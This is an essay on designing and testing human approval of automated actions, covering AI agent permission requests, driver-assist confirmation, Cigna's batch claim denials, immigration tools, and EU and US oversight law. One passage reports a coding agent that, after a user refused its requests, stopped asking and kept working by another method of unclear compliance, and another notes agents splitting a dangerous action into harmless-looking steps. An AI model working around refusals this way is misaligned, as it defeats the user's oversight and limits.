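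The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, wants cars to keep asking drivers for confirmation. Its *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* says the driver should initiate or confirm every automated lane change. Its *Partial automation safeguards* says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and that it can let drivers' attention wander more easily. Billings similarly hoped that regular requests would keep pilots involved.

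In the first IIHS ratings, published in 2024, systems performed best on driver involvement, the category that includes lane changes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). But the ratings measure how a system works, so a car can meet the requirement even if its driver confirms lane changes out of habit, pressing the stalk without looking at the next lane.

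IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which drivers overwhelmingly preferred to trigger lane changes themselves. But Tesla's early testers overwhelmingly told the company that they liked using the feature. They had joined a programme to try new features, so they were probably more willing than most drivers to let the car act. People may also value control more when imagining a system than after confirming hundreds of its suggestions.

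Neither source shows whether drivers who give up confirmation trust the car's judgement or are tired of pressing the stalk. Drivers may also judge each decision separately, as they did in the simulator experiment, where they accepted automatic braking more readily than a blocked lane change. A driver might trust a car to keep its distance and still want to choose her own lane.

International rules have also moved away from confirmation. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains in charge. It entered into force on 22 September 2024, according to the vehicle-regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refers to both driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres. The driver is responsible for both, though a system that initiates a manoeuvre must be designed to follow national traffic rules. Governments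 later removed the references to system-initiated manoeuvres to prevent misinterpretation because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, nobody had yet proposed approving them.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft that would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways or on the wheel on any type of road. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the technology risky. The working party's endorsement did not itself change the regulation, but sent the draft on to the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations.

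GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stronger requirements for monitoring drivers but worried that the changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. Monitoring may keep a driver's eyes on the road more reliably than a request for permission that she can answer by habit. But a camera that tracks where she is looking can't detect whether she has judged the gap in the next lane.

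## How can a request be designed and tested so that approval is informed?

A good request shows exactly what the system will do, whether anyone can undo it, and what information the system lacks. It also arrives early enough for the person to change the plan. Each of these improvements has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the approver's time. Some of the most effective designs are also the ones people like least, so designers have to measure whether a new request helps people catch errors instead of relying on which request people prefer.

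### The action and its side effects

People often look at only part of a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 48 percent believed they read requests carefully and 34 percent said they skimmed them. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter focused on the command or title. A designer who wants people to notice an action's target should therefore put it where a skimming reader will look.

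An approval request should take the target, such as a date, from the action itself, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise three AI agents as they booked travel, edited images and did similar tasks. The most common error was a mismatch between the step the agent listed and the step it took. In one case, the agent listed clicking on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. If the agent had used that description to request approval, even a careful reader would have approved the wrong date.

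When an agent calls another program through a structured interface, it has to name an operation, such as a transfer, and fill in details, such as the amount and account number. Software can copy these values straight into the approval request. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, consider such calls easier to inspect and to check against rules than an agent's clicks on a screen. But someone has to build the interface for each service, and an exact command can still be unreadable to the person who must approve it, in which case the request also needs to state the effect in plain language.

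A request should also state the action's side effects. The Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, and agents cause the same problem. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Listing every expected change would help, though a long list may make the important one hard to notice.

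People also want to know whether they can recover from a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be reversed and how, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if it can't. This advice is based on what practitioners said about their decisions, and the researchers did not test a request designed this way. A "reversible" label could also make people careless. Restoring a database from last night's backup, for example, loses everything entered since then. A request would be more useful if it stated what the recovery would lose and how long it will remain possible.

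### What the system does not know

Two studies of ice on aircraft show why a request should convey uncertainty. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both lead to a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. Most approval requests resemble the command display because they present an action without the conditions that led to it. Adding the system's diagnosis lets the approver compare it with what she can see for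 herself.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use an icing aid better if they knew how confident it was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. Those who saw the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests that the display weakened automation bias.

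This is some of the best evidence for any change to a request, because the participants were experts and the researchers measured both their actions and their beliefs. The display seems to have helped pilots tell doubtful cases from safe ones.

A confidence display helps only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Designers can check this by grouping past proposals by confidence. If the system was 90 percent confident in each of 100 proposals, about 90 of them should have been right. If only 70 were, the display would encourage people to approve proposals they might otherwise have questioned. Where a system can't estimate its confidence well, the request can still name specific missing information, such as "no recent kidney test" for a drug whose dose depends on kidney function.

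### Plans, checkpoints and single actions

An agent can ask about its whole plan, about each action, or at a few points along the way. Asking about the plan lets the person correct a misunderstanding before any work begins. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. But a plan can't include details the agent discovers later, such as the price of a hotel room. Asking about each action covers those details but takes more time. One of the eight people Zhou and colleagues watched would rather have done the job alone than check everything the agent did.

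Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to place checkpoints between these extremes. They assumed that once an agent makes a mistake, everything that follows is wrong until a person finds the first error and the agent redoes the work from there. If each step is right with probability p, the chance that the first error comes at the mth step after a checkpoint is pᵐ⁻¹·(1 − p). They used these chances to weigh the time a person spends checking against the expected time spent finding errors and redoing steps, working backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

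Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90 percent of the time, and so gets the whole task right only 35 percent of the time. If step 2 is wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. A checkpoint after step 5 reduces that to four. If step 9 is wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the checkpoint only shortens the search for the error.

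Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task under two conditions, with the model's checkpoints or with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5 percent. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

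People also spent 38 percent less time on each check because they had to consider only the most recent steps. Asking more often made each question easier in this case, whereas asking the same kind of question more often can lead to approval fatigue.

The savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the model was based on an agent that got between 87.5 and 93 percent of its steps right. An agent that got 99 percent right would complete a ten-step task correctly about 90 percent of the time, and most checkpoints would reveal no errors. People were also poor judges of when to check. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and needed few checks, although its steps had the highest error rate of the three tasks.

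A more important limit for management by consent is that people at these checkpoints reviewed steps the agent had already taken. This works for a shopping basket, which they can correct before paying, but it would be too late for a payment or the deletion of a file that has no backup. The model also measures only time, so a wrong payment counts only as the minutes needed to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

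### More scrutiny for greater consequences

Designers can decide which actions need an approval checkpoint by sorting them by the harm they could do. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose 12 classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse. The first class is reading records. Drafting a document is fully reversible, messages to customers are hard to reverse, and a wire transfer is irreversible. The last class is creating other agents or giving them credentials, which can multiply any mistake.

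Sorting actions in this way can reverse a designer's first impression of which system is safer. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by actions alone, an agent that reads files without asking is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Confidential data can make the first agent considerably riskier, so the class of action shouldn't be the only consideration.

Some systems and guidelines already use tiers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's guidance on agents calls for human approval when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, when an agent behaves unusually, or when it reaches a limit the user has set.

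Tiers let approvers save their attention for the requests that matter, but agents can divide a dangerous action into steps that each look harmless. One agent might retrieve an account number, a second prepare a transfer and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues therefore want tests to cover the whole chain. For the same reason, a request should describe the final result as well as the step being approved.

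### Making people think before they answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think before continuing. For example, a system might hide its advice until the person has given their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared three forcing designs with two designs that only explained the AI's recommendations. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. Approvers who dislike such thinking may need the most help, but would probably gain less.

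Later experiments suggest that what a forcing function makes people think about also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to complete writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

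The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds by surveying its users would probably pick the less effective one.

Questions about assumptions may work well because they direct attention to something the plan leaves out. A plan to summarise customer reviews can be clear and still assume that all the reviews are genuine. However, a poor draft does less damage than a wrong payment, and these experiments were too short to show whether people would still think about a question after seeing it a hundred times.

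Withholding information is a less promising way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the person to work out the rest. In one task, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations did better. The tasks may explain why these results differ from Buçinca and colleagues', since a full explanation is most useful when people can easily check it.

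A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to be more willing to accept extra effort, whereas consumers usually abandon systems that demand it. Asking approvers to decide before they see the system's suggestion also removes much of the benefit of automation, because they have to repeat the system's work. A designer could reserve this step for the few actions that would do the most harm.

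### What yes and no mean

If someone approves the same kind of action 20 times, a system might also misinterpret this as a sign that she no longer wants to be asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people also approve out of habit, fatigue or haste. One practitioner said he would read nothing if he had a three-hour deadline, and a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time. A system that learned from such approvals would stop asking for permission just when people were no longer checking the requests. It would be safer to offer standing permission as a separate choice and state exactly what it covers.

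A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits he had tried to set. Users often want the agent to look for another way. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may be happy for it to finish the task without them, but she may also mean that it must not use her passwords at all, wherever it finds them.

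The study therefore recommends giving people one way to refuse an action and another to refuse the whole approach. Each refusal would then require an extra decision, and nobody has yet shown how well people would use the two options. But refusals are much rarer than approvals, so the extra decision would seldom interrupt anyone.

### How to test whether people are checking

Hsu and colleagues propose that banks judge an agent's supervision by what the approvers do. If an agent needs approval for every important action, the records should show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If people approve by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply.

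In the proposal's most informative test, the bank occasionally sends an approver a request with an important error planted in it, and software blocks the action before it can do harm. This directly measures how often people catch errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but during approvers' ordinary work. The other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
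|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | How often people stop the kinds of error that the testers planted | Whether they would stop errors the testers didn't think of |
| False rejection rate | How many good actions the checking prevents | Anything, until someone works out which rejected proposals were right |
| Time to decide | That an approval came too quickly for the person to have read the request | That a slower approver was reading |
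| Edits | That people engage with the details | Whether their changes removed errors or added them |
| Trust questionnaire | How reliable people believe the system to be | Whether they check its proposals |

Questionnaires are more useful if they ask for an estimate that researchers can compare with the facts, because a trust rating from one to seven has no correct answer. McGuirl and Sarter compared pilots' estimates of an aid's accuracy with its real accuracy, so they could tell that one group was better calibrated. Such estimates still don't show how people will behave, since Skitka's students underrated their aid but usually followed it when it was wrong.

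Planted errors have to be rare, or people will start to look for them and do better than usual. Measuring any one person is therefore slow. If an approver catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 75 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 51 to 91 percent. Catching 150 of 200 would narrow the range to about 68 to 81 percent. At one planted error a week, she would need almost four years to see 200, whereas a team of 40 would see that many in five weeks. This makes the method much better for comparing two request designs than for ranking employees.

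Ranking employees could also do harm. An approver who fears punishment for missing a planted error may reject anything unfamiliar, which would raise both her catch rate and her false rejection rate. Hsu and colleagues say such testing needs protections for workers and safeguards against punitive use. Their proposal is a working draft, and they say it is an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A bank would also have to repeat the tests after major changes, because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes.

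### A payment request, redesigned

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An email that seems to come from one of them, Harlow Paper, gives a new bank account. The agent updates its records, prepares the next payment and displays this request: "Process payment for invoice 4471? Allow / Deny / Always allow". The request doesn't mention the new account, so a careful employee might check that the invoice is genuine, which it is, and click "Allow" even if a fraudster sent the email.

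A better request would read:

> Pay £48,200 to Harlow Paper for invoice 4471? The money will go to a new account ending 3390. The last 14 payments went to the account ending 7712. Approving this will also make the new account the default for future payments. The new account number came from an email on 1 December. Nobody has confirmed it with the supplier. You can cancel until 4 p.m. today. After that, the money may be impossible to recover.

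The employee can approve the payment only after she phones the supplier on a number the company already had and enters the last four digits of the account number the supplier reads out. She can also correct the details, refuse this payment, or forbid the agent to send money to the new account by any method, but she can no longer choose "Always allow".

| Change | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
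| Software copies the amount and account from the payment instruction | Zhou and colleagues saw agents describe their own actions wrongly | The software needs access to the instruction |
| The request lists the change to future payments | Olson and Sarter's pilots often missed additions they didn't expect | More to read |
| It states where the number came from and that nobody has confirmed it | McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots did better when they knew how confident the aid was | The system must record its sources |
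| It gives a deadline for cancelling | *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing reversibility, but did not test it | The company must delay the payment |
| The employee gets the digits from the supplier | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think reduced over-reliance | A phone call, and some annoyance |
| She can refuse either this payment or any use of the new account | *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate refusals, on the basis of interviews and a survey | An extra choice |
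| She can't click "Always allow" | None directly; *Let the Agent Do It?* warns only that repeated approval may not be a stable preference | More requests later |

The agent should also ask about the new account when the email arrives, before it prepares any payments. Zhou and colleagues found that checkpoints saved the most time when they caught early errors, and an early check here would also protect every later payment. Once someone has confirmed the account, requests to approve routine payments to it could be much shorter.

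The company could test the redesign by giving half its staff the old request and half the new one. It would plant a few altered account numbers in each group's requests and block those payments before any money left. It should also include some genuine account changes, to measure how often staff refuse those and leave suppliers unpaid.

The phone call will probably cause most of any improvement, because it is the only change that adds evidence from outside the company's records and the email. To test this, a third group could make the call but otherwise see the old request. If that group caught as many altered accounts as the group with the full redesign, the company could keep the call and shorten the text.

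## Who is responsible for an action that a person approved?

The person who approved a harmful action often gets the blame, even if she had little chance of catching the error. Suppose the employee in the payment example had seen only the original request, clicked "Allow" and sent £48,200 to a fraudster. The company's records would show her name and the time of her decision, but they might not show that the request left out the new account number or that her manager expected her to clear 200 payments before lunch.

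An approval step can make it easier to find one responsible person but harder to see who else was responsible. If a named employee approves an incorrect payment to a supplier, the supplier needs someone at the company to explain and correct it, and she can do that. But it would be unfair to dismiss her for missing something the company didn't show her.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, a network for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technological system. This can be accidental or intentional.

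Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers. Uber had also decided to put one person in each car instead of two.

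The Uber driver was partly at fault, but she alone faced criminal charges, even though Uber had far more control over the software, the staffing and the monitoring. Someone who approves actions may be even more exposed to blame than the driver, who failed to step in, because an approval leaves a record. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" left such a record.

To decide how much blame an approver deserves, an investigator could ask whether a competent person in the same position would probably have caught the error. Testing the approver's colleagues with planted errors of the same kind can help answer this. If they catch nine in ten, she may well have been careless. If they catch one in ten, the organisation should have known that its approval step rarely worked, and punishing her would do little to protect future customers.

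### Can a human check excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even before an accident. Green reviewed research on how people interact with algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people can't provide the protection that policymakers expect. Officials who assume otherwise gain a false sense of security. They may adopt an algorithm they would have considered too dangerous to use without human oversight, and the people who sold or chose it become less accountable for the harm it does.

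A city might reject software that cuts off benefits automatically but accept the same software if a caseworker has to confirm each cut. If the caseworker catches almost none of the errors, nearly as many people lose their benefits wrongly, but the city can also tell its critics that a human makes the final decision.

Green proposes making institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency plans to use. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review this justification.

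This argument is strongest where an agency treats the presence of a person as proof of safety, and weaker as a claim about what people can do. Pilots made better decisions when they could see an icing aid's confidence level, and West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than members of the public did. These results suggest that some oversight can work under suitable conditions, but they also support Green's demand that agencies produce evidence that their own oversight works.

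### Someone who can answer for the decision

People affected by a decision have reasons to want a human to make it, regardless of how many of the software's errors she catches. They can ask her for an explanation, tell her about circumstances the software didn't consider, and ask her to make an exception. If she refuses, they can complain about her to someone else.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting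 a machine make the decision.

Ramos could accept responsibility in a way that software can't. He also had real authority, air support and direct contact with the people whose reports he relied on, which many approvers lack. But his willingness to answer for the decision did not prevent the mistake. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change how they used automation. Naming a responsible person may be worthwhile for those who are harmed, even where it does little to prevent harm.

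When the person becomes involved also matters. An approver usually sees what the system shows her before the action. Someone who hears an appeal can also see what the affected person sends, which may be the evidence the system lacked. An organisation can therefore have an ineffective approval step and a good appeals process. But an appeals process helps only those who use it, as the insurer Cigna's customers found.

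### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna handled these reviews for some cheaper tests and procedures. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna accepted that test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor. If the doctor approved the denial, Cigna refused the claim.

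Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

For comparison, Cigna's targets for other reviews included four minutes for a request to authorise treatment in advance, according to a 2024 article by the same news organisations, which PNHP republished. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

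Cigna called the 2023 report "biased and incomplete" and said PXDX did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and could not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. But a former Cigna executive told ProPublica that the company had been paying these claims before PXDX. A 2014 company presentation supports this account for one nerve test. Cigna was paying every claim for it without review, and expected PXDX to turn down more than 17,800 of them a year and save about $2.4 million.

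That is a saving of about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Signing in batches removed most of the cost of review but kept the doctor's signature. The earlier rule for when to ask helps explain why an insurer might accept batch signing. A wrong denial costs the patient money and saves the insurer money, so the insurer has little financial reason to pay for reviews that catch more wrong denials.

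The documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Many may have been for tests that Cigna's policies did not cover. A 1.2-second review is strong evidence that nobody considered the patient's circumstances, but it doesn't prove that the patient should have received the money.

Cigna wrongly refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

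Van Terheyden's letter had a doctor's name on it from the start, but he got his money through the independent review. He also had medical knowledge and unusual persistence. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. PBS reports that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them.

Suppose that a tenth of 300,000 denials are wrong and that 5 percent of the people wrongly denied file an appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the insurer corrects 1,500 mistakes and leaves 28,500 uncorrected. The number of successful appeals therefore understates how many errors the approval step lets through, because most people never appeal.

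Two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they claim PXDX violates the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue.

California has since made its rules more specific. Under a law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna already had doctors sign its denials, so that requirement alone would have changed little. The more useful part of the law is the duty to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor can't do without opening the file.

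### When only a refusal needs a reason

The UK Home Office, which runs the country's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It recommends which case an official should consider next and what action might be appropriate. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations on deportation and the conditions of immigration bail. The group reports that officials have to explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it.

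According to a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC "provides recommendations only" and is not an automated decision-making tool. It said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for how many to accept. Even if all of this is true, the need to explain a rejection could push officials towards acceptance.

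Suppose an official takes five minutes to check each recommendation and ten more to write a reason if she rejects it. On a day with 60 cases, she needs five hours if she accepts them all and six if she rejects six. She can notice the difference even if her managers set no target. If she is unsure about a case late in the day, accepting the recommendation is the easier choice.

The Home Office may have a good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, since the explanations can show what the tool gets wrong. But when an official accepts a recommendation without giving a reason, there is no way to tell whether they thought about the case or only clicked. If the recommendation leads to action against someone, that person may have no record of human reasoning to challenge. The Home Office could also ask for a short reason for each acceptance, or for a random sample of them if explaining them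 all would take too long. Somebody would have to read the reasons, because officials might paste in the same sentence each time.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. The group filed it with the ICO in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools. The published evidence shows a design that favours accepting recommendations, but it doesn't show how often officials accept wrong ones. Measuring that would require comparing their decisions with the facts of each case.

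### Would approving everything satisfy the law?

If an approver can satisfy a legal rule by saying yes to every proposal without reading it, the rule doesn't guarantee that she checks what she signs. The table applies this test to the California law, two European laws and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

| Rule | Would her approvals satisfy it? | What could expose her? |
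|---|---|---|
| California's law on medical necessity | No, because she has to consider the patient's circumstances | Records of which files she opened and for how long |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, because it mainly governs the design of the system | Planted errors |
| EU AI Act, two-person check | No, because each person has to verify the match | Planted false matches, given to each person separately |
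| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because her part in the decision is only a formality | Her reasons, and how often she departs from the system's advice |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's design could comply, but she would not be using appropriate care | Realistic exercises that include wrong targets |

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and migration. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

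A person can have all of these abilities and still approve everything without using them. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a well-trained person can also approve without reading. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" if nobody ever catches an error, and could cite missed planted errors as evidence.

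The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person catches 60 percent of false matches, together they catch 84 percent when their mistakes are independent, but still only 60 percent when they miss the same ones, for example because both are looking at the same blurred picture. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

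These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In both cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

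Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An approver who never reads the proposals would fail this test, though the guidance does not specify how much reading is enough. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is similarly treated as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Home Office's statement that staff can accept or reject IPIC's recommendations therefore does not by itself show that their involvement is meaningful.

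The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

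The ruling shifts some responsibility from the person at the end of the process to the company whose software shaped the result, the reverse of a moral crumple zone. It also prevents a situation where the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA didn't have to. Such scores can still be lawful if an exception applies.

Courts will have to work out how heavily an approver can rely on a system's output before that output counts as the decision. A high rate of agreement with the system can't settle this alone. If regulators looked only at the rate, a bank could lower it by telling its staff to reject a few applications at random. Better evidence would be whether the staff had other information, used it, and changed the result when it contradicted the system.

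### Human judgment in weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and show them to the operator, as long as the operator controls which ones it attacks. A weapon that proposes targets and waits for approval can therefore count as semi-autonomous.

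This classification affects which weapons are reviewed. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them, but a weapon that is only ever meant to work semi-autonomously is exempt. The operator's approval thus replaces a check by the institution, which is close to what worries Green. If operators approve every target, the weapon may in practice select its own targets without having gone through the review for weapons that do so.

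The directive contains other safeguards. People who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. An operator who approves everything would not be meeting that requirement. The military must test the weapons realistically and certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. But the directive does not set a minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch.

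Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has less time to decide than a drone crew watching a building. But a flexible standard makes it hard for an operator to know beforehand what she has to do, and others can more easily decide afterwards that she did too little.

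Just Security also describes a case in which it is unclear what a person has approved. A commander authorises a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has split up. If the drones then search for individual tanks and attack unlawfully, it is uncertain whether the commander is responsible. Limiting the approval to a set time and area would settle part of this question. The directive already requires weapons to complete an attack within limits that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request approval again.

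The directive's wording may change often. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, or by early September, according to NOTUS. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also calls for a review every year.

Congress may set its own requirements. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, whereas the 2023 directive requires designs that allow them to. An operator who approves everything would find it harder to meet the Senate's version. The draft would also make the military keep records of how its systems select targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these records and reports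 to examine what the system showed an operator before she said yes, and whether other operators had nearly made the same mistake.
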